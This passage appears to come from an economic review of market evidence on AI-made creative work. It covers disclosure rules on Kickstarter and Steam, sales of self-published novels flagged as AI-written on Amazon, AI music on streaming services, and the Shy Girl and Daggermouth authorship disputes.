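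Funds fell to 60.2% of their expected level and the number of backers to 76.1%, so the average pledge must have fallen too, by about a fifth (60.2 / 76.1 = 0.79). This figure is rough because Wang and Liang estimated the two falls separately and used logarithms, which describe a typical project better than the total money raised.

A fall of a fifth in the average pledge also doesn't mean that each backer was willing to pay a fifth less. Backers usually choose from a list of rewards at set prices, so the average can fall because the keenest collectors stay away or because creators offer cheaper rewards.

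### How creators described their AI use

Among projects that disclosed AI use, the size of the loss depended on how much AI they used and how they described it. Wang and Liang used a language model to sort the disclosures by extent of AI use, detail and candour, and a word-scoring program to measure enthusiasm. With the other features held constant, projects in which AI produced most of the output raised about 55% less than those in which it played a supporting role. Projects raised about twice as much when their disclosures were detailed rather than vague, and also about twice as much when they were personal and candid rather than impersonal. Projects with very enthusiastic disclosures raised about 40% less.

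Creators who explain their AI use carefully probably also plan better and make better videos, so better wording may not have caused all of the difference. To test the wording, Wang and Liang ran four online experiments with 318 people in total. Each person read a description adapted from a real project, with one of two versions of its AI disclosure, and rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to pledge.

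| What varied in the disclosure | Willingness to pledge when high | When low |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of AI use | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Detail | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Candour | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Enthusiasm | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The differences are large, but participants didn't have to pledge any money. Every version also disclosed some AI use, so the experiments show that wording matters but not how much disclosure itself reduces sales.

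Wang and Liang propose two reasons for the differences. The first is that heavy AI use makes the creator seem less competent. Average competence ratings were 2.6 with heavy AI use and 5.8 with light use, and this gap accounted for most of the drop in willingness to pledge. The second is that people suspect "AI washing", or exaggerating a product's AI to make it look more advanced. Gushing disclosures raised this suspicion from 2.3 to 5.5, and suspicious people also thought the creator less competent. Both reasons have more to do with whether the creator can deliver a good product than with any special value in human work.

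### Did the disclosures cause the loss?

The main evidence that the rule caused the loss is the timing, since Wang and Liang found no clear change in the gap between AI-related and other projects in the year before the rule. But the rule may have changed which projects counted as AI-related. Before August 2023, creators could choose to mention AI only when they thought it would help sell the project. Afterwards, an illustrator who might have left out that her backgrounds were AI-generated had to disclose it. If projects like hers usually raise less, adding them to the AI-related group would lower its average even if no backer cared about the disclosure. ChatGPT and cheap image generators were also spreading during those two years, so the quality of AI-related projects may have changed.

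Many of the AI-related projects seem not to have disclosed their AI use. After the rule, only about 6% of projects disclosed AI use, while keywords identified 15% as AI-related over the whole period. If that share was similar in both years, about six in ten AI-related projects had no disclosure. For disclosure alone to explain the average fall in funding, the projects that disclosed AI use would have had to lose nearly three quarters of their funding.

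Wang and Liang also compared projects that disclosed AI use with similar projects from before the rule, and estimated a 63% loss of funds. But creators didn't have to report AI use then, so many of the earlier projects may not have used any. The 63% could therefore include differences between projects made with and without AI, as well as the effect of disclosure.

The keywords also cover a lot of work that isn't art. A security camera that uses "computer vision" and a comic with AI-generated pictures both count as AI-related. Wang and Liang adjust for category but report one average for the whole site, so we can't tell whether comics lost more than gadgets. The concern about AI washing suggests that technology projects strongly affect that average, since few people would suspect an illustrator of exaggerating her use of AI.

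A Kickstarter pledge is partly patronage and partly a bet that the creator will deliver. If audiences pay to support a creator they trust to deliver, disclosing AI use should reduce pledges on Kickstarter more than it reduces sales in most other markets. However, backers who care only about the product could also pledge less. The product doesn't exist yet, so they can't look at it as they could a finished print, and AI use is one of the few clues to how good it will be.

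### Games on Steam

Steam, which sells finished games, has required AI disclosures since January 2024. *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz's count of 53,597 releases, found that about a third of new games had a disclosure by mid-2026. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so analysts estimate them from the number of reviews. Games with an AI disclosure were only about 55% as likely as other games released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales.

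Burton (2025) found a similar result in *AI in Games*, written for the data firm Game Oracle. He counted the first-month reviews of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025. Games with an AI disclosure averaged four reviews and games without one averaged seven, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reported that games with a disclosure had about 53% fewer reviews after Burton adjusted for publisher, developer experience and type of game.

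Burton estimated how many reviews a game would get if its developer used AI, compared with the same developer not using it. His estimate therefore includes any harm that AI does to the game itself, so "stigma", which suggests that buyers reject games because of the label, may be too narrow a term. A game with ugly AI-generated art would probably sell badly even if Steam had no disclosure rule.

Developers may also differ in ways that Burton couldn't measure. Game Oracle calculated that a hidden factor could explain the gap if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22%. A small budget might well do both, because a developer who can't afford an artist has a reason to generate the art and probably can't afford much advertising either.

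The disclosures suggest that many of these games were made with little effort. Fragwyz compared the AI disclosures of 138 successful games with those of 400 flops. Among the flops, 72% of disclosures mentioned AI-generated art and 35% were ten words or fewer, compared with 57% and 13% among the successes. As on Kickstarter, fuller disclosures were associated with better results, perhaps because careful developers write more in them.

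Many buyers may not see the disclosure, which sits at the bottom of the store page (Lynch, *Steam Quietly Changes AI Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Stuff's *Are video game developers using AI?* (2026) argues that disclosure means little if buyers can't find it or filter by it. The fewer buyers notice it, the more of the sales gap must have other causes, such as weaker games, less marketing or AI art that buyers recognise in the screenshots. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which held quality constant, buyers noticed who had designed each game but paid almost the same regardless.

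Burton found a larger gap for bigger and more accomplished developers. This is consistent with audiences punishing trusted names for using AI, but a gap would be easier to see among successful developers anyway, because a game that would have had only two reviews can't lose many.

The sales gap on Steam hasn't narrowed as AI has become more common. The share of new games with an AI disclosure rose from about 7% in early 2024 to about a third, but their success rate relative to other games barely changed. In the print example at the start, the AI penalty shrinks once buyers suspect that unlabelled work is also AI-made. Steam buyers may instead trust the disclosure rule and still assume that games without a disclosure are human-made. The gap would also persist if it came mainly from differences in quality and buyers ignored the disclosures.

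Researchers could learn more by comparing a game's sales before and after it added an AI disclosure, which would hold the game itself constant. Fragwyz found that 22% of higher-earning games with an AI disclosure had added it after release, many around the time Valve rewrote its disclosure rule in January 2026. But most games sell mainly at launch, so there might be few sales left to lose by the time the disclosure appears.

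### What players say in reviews

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that some developers complain that the disclosure alone attracts negative reviews, however little AI they used. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, has said the disclosures "make no sense" because nearly all games will soon involve AI.

*Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) searched 6,601 negative reviews for words linked to complaints about AI. These words appeared in 24.3% of negative reviews of games with an AI disclosure and 14.4% of those for other games. However, the list included words such as "lazy" and "soulless", which players also use about bad games made by people. The comparison group had only 19 games, and on a closely related measure the gap was 5 percentage points, with a margin of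 error of about 8 points.

Review scores are also hard to compare. In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) found that a typical game with an AI disclosure had 85.9% positive reviews, compared with 97.8% for one without. They warn that the comparison isn't fair because every game in the second group scored at least 80%, which is far from typical of Steam. Madanamootoo has an interest in playing down the gap, having co-founded an AI platform for game developers, but the warning is sound. In Game Oracle's broader sample, games without a disclosure had a median rating only about 4% higher among those with at least 100 reviews.

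Reviews also can't measure the sales that a disclosure prevents, because people who decide not to buy a game after reading its disclosure don't review it.

### Pictures and cars

Evidence from art marketplaces is thinner. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studied an image market after an advanced image generator leaked unexpectedly. Orders and total revenue rose, while the average price fell. The study didn't examine labels, but it shows why comparing the prices of labelled and unlabelled pictures would be a mistaken way to measure an AI penalty. AI pictures are cheaper to make, so sellers can charge less for them even if buyers like them just as much. A stock-image site could run a better test by keeping prices fixed and randomly varying how prominently it displays the AI label.

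*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a similar randomised test on an Asian car-sales website. The test varied the labels on summaries of customer reviews, so the result doesn't apply directly to creative work. When a summary listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, adding the label "AI-Generated" raised requests for dealer appointments from 1,752 to 2,164 but cut purchases from 70 to 38. When the summary listed only strengths, purchases barely changed, from 85 without the label to 87 with it.

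Choi and colleagues think shoppers trusted an AI to have read all the reviews and so took the weaknesses more seriously. There were few purchases, and this explanation is only a suggestion. But if it's right, an AI label can reduce sales because people trust the AI more, so a drop in sales after disclosure doesn't prove that buyers dislike AI work.

### What the rules require and what buyers see

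The rules differ in what they cover, and some of them never produce a label that a shopper would notice.

| Rule | What must be disclosed | What a shopper sees |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, from August 2023 | AI used to develop, design or promote a project | A "Use of AI" section on the project's page |
| Steam, from January 2024 | AI content in the game, including content generated during play, but not AI used only as a development tool | A notice at the bottom of the store page |
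| Barnes & Noble | AI-generated books, which publishers must label | The publisher's label, if there is one |
| China, from September 2025 | AI-generated content on the online services covered | A visible label, plus a hidden one in the file's data |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, from August 2026 | AI output in general, through marks that software can detect, and some content through visible notices | Usually nothing on a novel |

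Choi and colleagues give the start dates for the Chinese and European rules, and note that the United States has no general requirement to label AI content. Amazon's bookshop does not show readers an AI label, according to Dibia.

The EU's disclosure rule wouldn't normally require a publisher to tell readers that a romance novel was written by AI. Article 50, as adopted in 2024, requires AI companies to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect, except when a tool only helps with standard editing. People who publish AI content must tell the public about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, and about AI-written text on matters of public interest. A romance novel normally falls into neither category, and even text on matters of public interest is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An obviously artistic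 or fictional work that contains deepfakes needs only a notice that doesn't get in the way of enjoying it.

Most shoppers therefore depend on the store in practice, and a store doesn't always gain from requiring disclosure. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* presents a model in which the requirement benefits a platform only when AI work is valuable but not yet dominant, and when AI saves creators a substantial but not overwhelming amount. If AI work is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI without improving what's on offer. If it's very good, the rule lowers the value of work that viewers would otherwise have enjoyed. The model is theoretical, but if it holds, stores may lose interest in disclosure rules as AI improves, even if buyers still want them.

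### The Barnes & Noble dispute

In May 2026, James Daunt, chief executive of the American bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, said in a television interview that he had no problem selling AI-written books if they were clearly labelled, weren't copied from someone else's work and had readers who wanted them. Critics on social media threatened to boycott the chain, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Barnes & Noble CEO clarifies the bookseller's stance on AI-written books*.

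Daunt then told Rogelberg that the company's position was "a straightforward rejection of AI books". He said Barnes & Noble removes AI-generated books from its online catalogue, never knowingly orders them for its shops and demands that publishers label them. But he still wouldn't announce a ban. He asked whether a ban would cover only books written entirely by AI or also books more than half AI-generated, and suggested that readers might one day want AI-written programming manuals.

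The Blog Herald's *Barnes and Noble's chief executive said he has no problem* (2026) argues that a label would never have satisfied the critics, because they wanted the books gone, while people angry about mislabelling usually ask for better labels. If so, they objected to more than deception, since Daunt had made honest labelling a condition of sale. They may also have doubted that the labels would be honest. Daunt had admitted in the interview that "the chances are" some of the chain's roughly 300,000 titles were already AI-written without its knowledge.

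The dispute is weak evidence of what readers will pay. A threat to boycott is a stated preference, and it is easy to carry out if there is another bookshop nearby. The critics were trying to influence what the shop sells to everyone, not offering to pay more for a human-written book. And if Daunt is right about his stock, some of them may already have bought an AI-written book there without knowing it.

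## What buyers do when AI use is not disclosed

Most people who buy an AI-written book never learn that AI wrote it. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, Amazon requires self-publishing authors to declare AI-generated content (though not AI help with their own writing) but doesn't pass that information on to shoppers. Amazon's sales therefore show how much AI-written work people buy when nobody tells them, and how those purchases may affect human authors' earnings, but not how a label would change what people buy.

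### AI text in self-published novels

For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 14,419 self-published ebooks in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through the AI detector Pangram, which estimates whether a person or an AI generated a text, and matched the results to daily Amazon sales data supplied by one of the five largest publishers. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

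The researchers classed a book as having "substantial" AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of its passages. These books made up 20.0% of titles but earned 11.3% of revenue during the launch period, which ran from the first pre-orders to 90 days after release. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and earned 72.5% of revenue. On average, they earned about twice as much per title as books with substantial AI text.

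The paper also reports results for other cutoffs, which make it possible to work out earnings for narrower bands.

| Share of passages flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of revenue | Revenue per title (average book = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% | 1.15 |
| Up to 10% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 1.01 |
| 10% to 25% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 0.80 |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| Over 50% | 15.0% | 7.1% | 0.47 |

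Books with a little AI text earned about as much as the average book, while those with mostly AI text earned less than half as much.

Amazon didn't tell these buyers whether a human or an AI had written the books, so the twofold gap isn't a human premium. Buyers could see the cover, the description, the sample pages, the reviews and the author's name, and some had probably seen an advertisement. A human author with a better book, more loyal readers or a bigger marketing budget would have sold more copies even if no reader cared whether the author was human. Some readers may have recognised AI prose in the sample and decided not to buy, but in the sales data they look the same as readers who just found the sample dull.

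Timing probably explains part of the gap too. Books with a lot of AI text mostly came out later in the period, and new novels in most genres earned less by 2025 than in 2023, even if they contained no AI text.

Books with substantial AI text earned less mainly because they sold fewer copies. They accounted for 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue, so readers paid only about 8% less per copy for them than for books with no AI text.

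Still, their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about a fifth by mid-2026. The highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and took in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. So a novel with AI text can sell, at least when readers don't know about the AI.

Authors could succeed with many titles or only a few. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite press reports that a romance author called Coral Hart released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. The author name with the highest revenue from AI-heavy books took in $1.7 million from eight titles. The researchers suggest that some of these pen names may have built a loyal following, though they have no data to test this. If so, some readers are loyal to an author who may have written little of the books they read.

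Readers of these genres also don't seem to insist on original phrasing. The researchers looked for expressions of five or more words that appeared in at most five other books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books with none, and 19.1% in fiction that had won or been shortlisted for major literary prizes.

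### How human authors can lose income without losing their appeal

A human author's income can fall even if readers like her books as much as ever. Suppose readers spend $100,000 a month on 1,000 crime novels, an average of $100 per title. If AI adds another 1,000 titles and total spending rises to only $120,000, the average falls to $60. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution. In a lawsuit by authors against Meta, Judge Chhabria suggested that dilution could decide whether training AI on books counts as fair use.

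The main evidence of dilution is that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. But this comparison exaggerates dilution, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter, while by 2026 most had been out for a year or more, and novels tend to sell best at launch.

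Average earnings per selling book can fall sharply as older books accumulate, even if new books earn as much as they always did. Suppose authors release 1,000 books every quarter, and each book earns $100 in its first quarter and $5 in every later one. The average is $100 in the first quarter. In the thirteenth, 13,000 books earn a total of $160,000, or about $12 each.

The launch-period figures avoid this problem by comparing books at the same age. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genre groups. For books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the decline was not only due to weak AI books lowering the average. In the remaining group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35%. AI text had also spread later and less in that group than in any other, which fits the dilution explanation. But a fashion for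 fantasy could have had the same effect, and one exception among eight genre groups is weak evidence.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the books in their sample by sales within each genre. Books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in genres where AI books were rarest and about 63% in genres where they were most common. This doesn't prove that human authors lost sales. If human novels sell 800 copies and AI novels then sell 200, the human share drops from 100% to 80% without any human author selling fewer books.

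Subscription reading may strengthen dilution. Members of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription, pay a monthly fee to borrow as many of the included books as they like, so they can try an unknown author without paying extra. In genres where more titles were in the programme, books with no AI text led AI-heavy books by 8.5 percentage points less in share of sales. The researchers warn that the subscription may not have caused this difference, since genres differ in many other ways.

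Their data also don't separate subscription reading from ordinary purchases, and they calculate revenue by multiplying units by the listed price. Some of the revenue they count may therefore come from subscribers who paid nothing extra for the book. This makes the figures a poor guide to willingness to pay, even for readers who knew whether AI was used.

Prices for unlabelled novels show little sign of falling so far, although Akerlof's argument about used cars suggests that they should as buyers grow suspicious. Revenue in the sample grew faster than the number of copies sold, so the average price per copy rose by about a fifth. Launch discounts in the first quarter, when every book was new, could account for some of that rise. Most readers may also not suspect that the novels they are browsing were written by AI.

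### The wider book market

Reimers and Waldfogel studied all of Amazon's ebook categories, including non-fiction, where AI text is more common. They ran the first 1,000 words of 48,193 books through the same detector and used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales. Books containing AI text got about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. The gap may be larger than in the fiction study partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that had barely sold, which probably removed many of the weakest AI titles.

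Most of the gap reflects who uses AI. In a separate sample that followed authors over time, AI books released in 2023 got 89% fewer ratings than human-written ones. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the difference was about 35%. More than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, those whose earlier books had done worse were more likely to use AI.

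The remaining 35% isn't necessarily a reaction to AI either. AI may have made the books worse, or authors may have used it for books they cared less about. The gap between the same author's books with and without AI had shrunk by 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this to better models rather than to authors' experience with AI, which made no clear difference.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether human authors have suffered. Reimers and Waldfogel found that readers' use of human-written books stayed roughly constant, and that authors who were active before language models have released more books since 2024. Their revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these authors' output of books without AI has been stable. Chakrabarty and colleagues, however, found that the average novel with no AI text earned less.

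Both findings could be right, because Reimers and Waldfogel's measure mostly describes a typical book, while average revenue depends heavily on a few bestsellers. Human-written bestsellers could be earning less while the typical human-written book, which never earned much, does about as well as before. Self-published genre fiction may also be unusually vulnerable because its readers read many similar books. An author who keeps publishing may still be earning less from each book.

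Readers gain something from the extra choice. Economists measure this gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the surplus from new ebooks by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. They were much more optimistic in the first version of their paper, in January 2026, where they estimated that language models could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half.

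These estimates of a book's value to readers are based on choices readers made without knowing whether AI wrote it. If a reader enjoys an AI-written memoir because she thinks the events happened to someone, part of its value to her depends on a mistake, but the estimates count that value in full. They may be about right for thrillers, because a reader who only wanted a good plot loses nothing when she learns that AI wrote the book.

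### What detector errors could change

All these comparisons depend on the detector's accuracy. Pangram did very well when Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited several detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, but even a very accurate detector can misclassify books.

If the detector wrongly flags one human-written passage in 2,500 as AI (a false positive), about 8% of entirely human novels with 200 passages each would have at least one flagged passage and so wouldn't count as having no AI text. Such errors could make a human novel appear to contain a little AI text. They would rarely push one into the "substantial" group, because the detector would have to be wrong about more than a quarter of the book.

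AI text that detectors miss is a bigger problem, because it could make human-written books look more successful than they are. Dibia cites research in which detectors caught nearly all the literary prose that AI wrote from ordinary prompts, but almost none from a model trained further on one author's books. Sellers who train a model this way may also produce the best-selling AI books. Suppose one in twenty of the novels with "no AI text" was AI-written, and that these earned, on average, twice as much as the rest of that group. Moving them to the AI group would cut the earnings gap from about 2:1 to about 1.4:1.

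Reimers and Waldfogel could also have missed AI text that began after the first 1,000 words. But they checked the detector's result by assuming that AI accounts for all the growth in new releases since 2022 and calculating its share of releases from that growth alone. The result was close to the share the detector found. This check depends on the accuracy of release counts taken from Amazon's search pages, and Amazon disputes those counts. According to FlowingData, Amazon said that its internal figures didn't show releases tripling but wouldn't share those figures.

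### What readers say when they suspect AI

Some buyers suspect that a book is AI-written, and a few say so in reviews. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers on subjects from gardening to computer security. Only 38 of the reviews (4.4%) mentioned possible AI authorship. For books about generative AI, the figure was 13 of 37 reviews (35.1%), and all 13 were about the same three titles. No other category reached 6%. The share among all reviewers is probably much lower, since satisfied readers have less reason to accuse an author of using AI.

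In two of the reviews, the accusation was clearly just an insult, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One of these reviewers said the book read "like copied from ChatGPT".

Dibia could classify the reasoning in 36 of the reviews. Seven gave no evidence, and 19 mainly cited the prose style, shallow content or poor writing, which can all occur in human work too. Another seven cited stronger evidence, such as strange pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. One reader of a gardening guide said it had photos of the wrong plants and an invented author. Accusations are more convincing when several reviewers make them independently, and Dibia found four books with both repeated accusations and concrete evidence.

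A book's subject also affects how readers explain its faults. In reviews with strong complaints about shallow content, readers blamed AI 13.0% of the time for books about AI, compared with 4.4% for non-technical books. Books about AI may contain more AI-generated text, or their readers may just be more likely to think of AI.

Suspicion of AI use did no obvious damage to sales. Books accused of being AI-written had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, slightly better than the 7.0 for other books. The book with the most accusations averaged 4.1 stars across about 4,600 reviews, although half of its 18 critical reviews in the sample said AI had written it.

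This is only weak evidence that buyers don't care. Dibia studied only bestsellers, so the sample would leave out any book that suspicion had kept from selling well. Popular books also get more reviews, and so more chances of being accused. A shopper who looks only at the star rating won't learn that anyone suspects AI. Few accusations in reviews become as widely known as the one against *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that its publisher cancelled in 2026.

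### AI music: many uploads, few listeners

Music streaming services also charge a flat fee, so their figures have the same weakness as Kindle Unlimited's. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on its busiest days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening, Wendel (2026) reports for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. About a third of new uploads to Apple Music are AI-generated, but they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026).

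Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its service in 2025 were fraudulent. MacTechNews' *Apple Music* (2026) describes fraudsters who generate and upload thousands of tracks, then use click farms to play them automatically and collect royalties. If 85% of the plays are fake, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer, which is close to Apple's figure.

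These small shares don't show that listeners reject AI music. Fraudsters upload tracks without needing anyone to like them. The upload figures also cover only new music, while people spend much of their listening time on songs that are years or decades old. Most new songs by unknown human musicians get few plays too. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with tracks uploaded in the same week by equally unknown human artists.

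Deezer also makes AI music harder to come across by labelling it and keeping it out of recommendations. In July 2026, it announced that it would also delete AI tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer*). But labels can't fully explain the low share of listening. Apple Music was still only planning visible labels in August 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content*), and AI music had a tiny share there too.

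Even a tiny share of streaming can amount to many plays. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a major record label's finding that AI tracks with millions of plays remain unlabelled on services including Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube.

Many listeners have AI music in their collections without realising it. In Deezer's November 2026 survey, 74% of people who use streaming services thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57% already had at least one such track in their library. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of people would be wrong about their playlists.

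The 57% is weak evidence of strong demand, because a small amount of AI music is enough to produce it. If every library has 1,000 songs and one song in 1,200 is AI-generated, about 57% of libraries will contain at least one. Saving a song suggests that the listener liked it, or at least didn't mind it. It doesn't show that they would have saved it if they had known it was AI-generated, or that they would pay to avoid it.

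Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results. In its latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier. Use of the switch will show how many listeners care enough to change a setting, but not how many would pay for it.

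## What followed when books, songs and games were found or suspected to be AI-made

Scandals over AI use rarely give a clear test of demand for human-made work, because a publisher, an agent or a prize committee often steps in before buyers can react. A clear test would show whether sales fell after people heard that AI had made a book or song they believed was made by a person.

### Shy Girl

Mia Ballard, whose first novel had won her a following on social media, self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. According to the book newsletter litlaughluv (*A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations*), early reviews were fairly positive, and second-hand copies sold at inflated prices when the book disappeared from Amazon. Some readers therefore paid extra for a book that may consist largely of AI text, presumably believing that Ballard had written it.

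Hachette, one of the five biggest American publishers, then bought the rights. It released the novel in the UK in November 2025 and planned an American edition for spring 2026.

Accounts differ on when readers began to suspect the novel was AI-made. *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (Wall) dates the suspicion to mid-2025, when a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor complained that almost every noun had an adjective and that descriptions came in threes. *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* (Landymore) dates a similar post to January 2026. Late that month, a YouTube reviewer posted a nearly three-hour video arguing that the book was "ai slop". The video had more than 1.2 million views by March.

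According to SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy then tracked down the text of the UK edition and sent it to Pangram, whose detector was used in the Amazon studies. Pangram classed 78.4% of the text as AI-generated, and two other services agreed. The figure is the share of the book that looked AI-written, not the probability that AI wrote it.

McIlroy gave the story to *The New York Times*, whose own analysis found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives in the book, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. In March 2026, the newspaper presented its evidence to Hachette. The publisher cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one a day later, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

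Ballard denies using AI. She told *The New York Times* that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used it without her knowledge. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that earlier, when the video appeared, she said she wrote the book alone and an associate then did a lot of editing and formatting.

The detector score can't show who is right. A detector could flag a book almost throughout whether an editor had pasted each chapter of a human draft into a chatbot and asked for smoother prose, or the author had asked a chatbot to write the chapters. Ballard said she couldn't explain further because she was pursuing legal action. If that action brings out her original draft and the file the editor returned, they would be much better evidence than any detector score.

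### What the cancellation says about readers

Hachette had sold about 1,800 print copies in the UK. That is few for a book with thousands of Goodreads ratings, but many fans may already have owned the self-published edition. The total also covers about four months, partly before the video and partly after it, so it doesn't show whether the accusations put buyers off.

American readers never got the chance to buy or reject Hachette's edition in their own shops, though some had ordered it from Britain. Hachette also had reasons to cancel that didn't depend on how readers would respond. It may have thought Ballard had broken its rule that authors must disclose AI use. Wall suggests that copyright mattered too, because American law protects only work with a human author, and without copyright a publisher can't stop others from selling the same text.

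Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that decisions like Hachette's tend to reflect "a market position" more than an ethical principle. That would mean Hachette acted because readers and reviewers had begun to object. But readers had been objecting for months, and Hachette withdrew the book only after a newspaper called. Hachette says it investigated at length, which SHuSH doubts. McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody at the company knew about the online discussion. If he is right, Hachette was willing to sell a book that some readers already suspected was AI-made, as long as the suspicion stayed on Reddit and YouTube.

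There is little evidence from after the cancellation. litlaughluv reported that leftover British copies were still on sale and that many readers planned to try the book out of curiosity, but Goodreads had disabled reviews, so its ratings can't show how opinions changed after the news. Some readers had also turned against Ballard because the original cover used a painting by the artist Whyn Lewis without permission. Even complete weekly sales figures would not separate the effects of the two controversies.

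### A bestseller that survived the accusation

H. M. Wolfe's self-published dystopian romance *Daggermouth* topped Amazon charts, and Simon & Schuster then signed Wolfe to a two-book deal worth at least $1 million. On 27 July 2026, the day before the hardcover came out, *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged about 60% of the book as AI-generated.

The result came from Chakrabarty's study of self-published ebooks. The study named no titles, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) suggests that the magazine's reporter, Will Oremus, learned about this book in an interview. Oremus wrote that there was no definitive proof. Wolfe denied using AI, and Simon & Schuster said nobody should draw conclusions from detectors that produce false positives.

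The book debuted at number one on the *New York Times* hardcover fiction list of 16 August. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carried a *Wall Street Journal* article on the scandals, quotes Chakrabarty asking why Simon & Schuster would drop a book that people already liked.

On TikTok, Wolfe's defenders mostly argued that she hadn't used AI. One said that only "an actual human being" could have written the novel, and urged others to buy it. Fans like her could care a great deal about human authorship and still buy *Daggermouth* because they don't believe the detector, so their purchases don't show that romance readers are indifferent to who writes their books. Some probably bought it to support an author they thought the press had wronged.

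The number one position is also limited evidence because the *Times* dates its lists about two weeks after the sales they count. The list therefore covered the week of release, including pre-orders from before the accusation. Later weeks would be more useful, especially if compared with the declines of other novels that started at number one. Publicity may also have helped sales. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's author bought a copy after writing about the dispute.

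Another novelist, S. M. Sloane, wrote in a post that she couldn't tell whether Wolfe had used AI, and defended familiar plots as the reason she reads the genre. In the same post she advertised her next book as "fully human-written". She evidently thinks the claim will help sales, even among readers who want familiar plots.

### Deals that ended before publication

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian-born graduate student in Texas, attracted bids from 14 American publishers for his first crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. An imprint of Macmillan won with an offer of more than $2 million, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026). Niumata's *The $2.5 Million Question* reports that, after allegations of AI use, Falade's agents questioned him in detail and believed his denial. But at another meeting on 29 July 2026, they decided they could no longer vouch for how he had written the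 book, and the deal collapsed.

Falade says that he used AI only for research and that he has time-stamped drafts and dated messages that show the novel developing. Some people, including Holloway in *News Summary*, blame the publisher for dropping him, but the agents pulled out first.

This case comes close to isolating the effect of doubt about a work's origin. Within weeks, a manuscript worth more than $2 million lost its deal, with no reported change to the text. Unlike a reader, though, a publisher pays for the exclusive right to sell a book, and that right may be worth little if AI wrote the text. The publisher would also risk a public scandal. The collapse may be better evidence of these risks than of what readers would have paid.

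Agents and publishers seem to fear readers' reactions. In an essay for Fortune (2026), a writer says their AI-assisted memoir scored 9.5 out of 10 in a Publishers Weekly competition whose judges knew about the AI. The writer says agents and publishers disappear when they learn how the book was made because they are "terrified of an anti-AI public". This explanation comes from a disappointed seller, and the agents may have had other reasons. But if it's right, publishers are turning away books because of a reaction they expect but have not observed.

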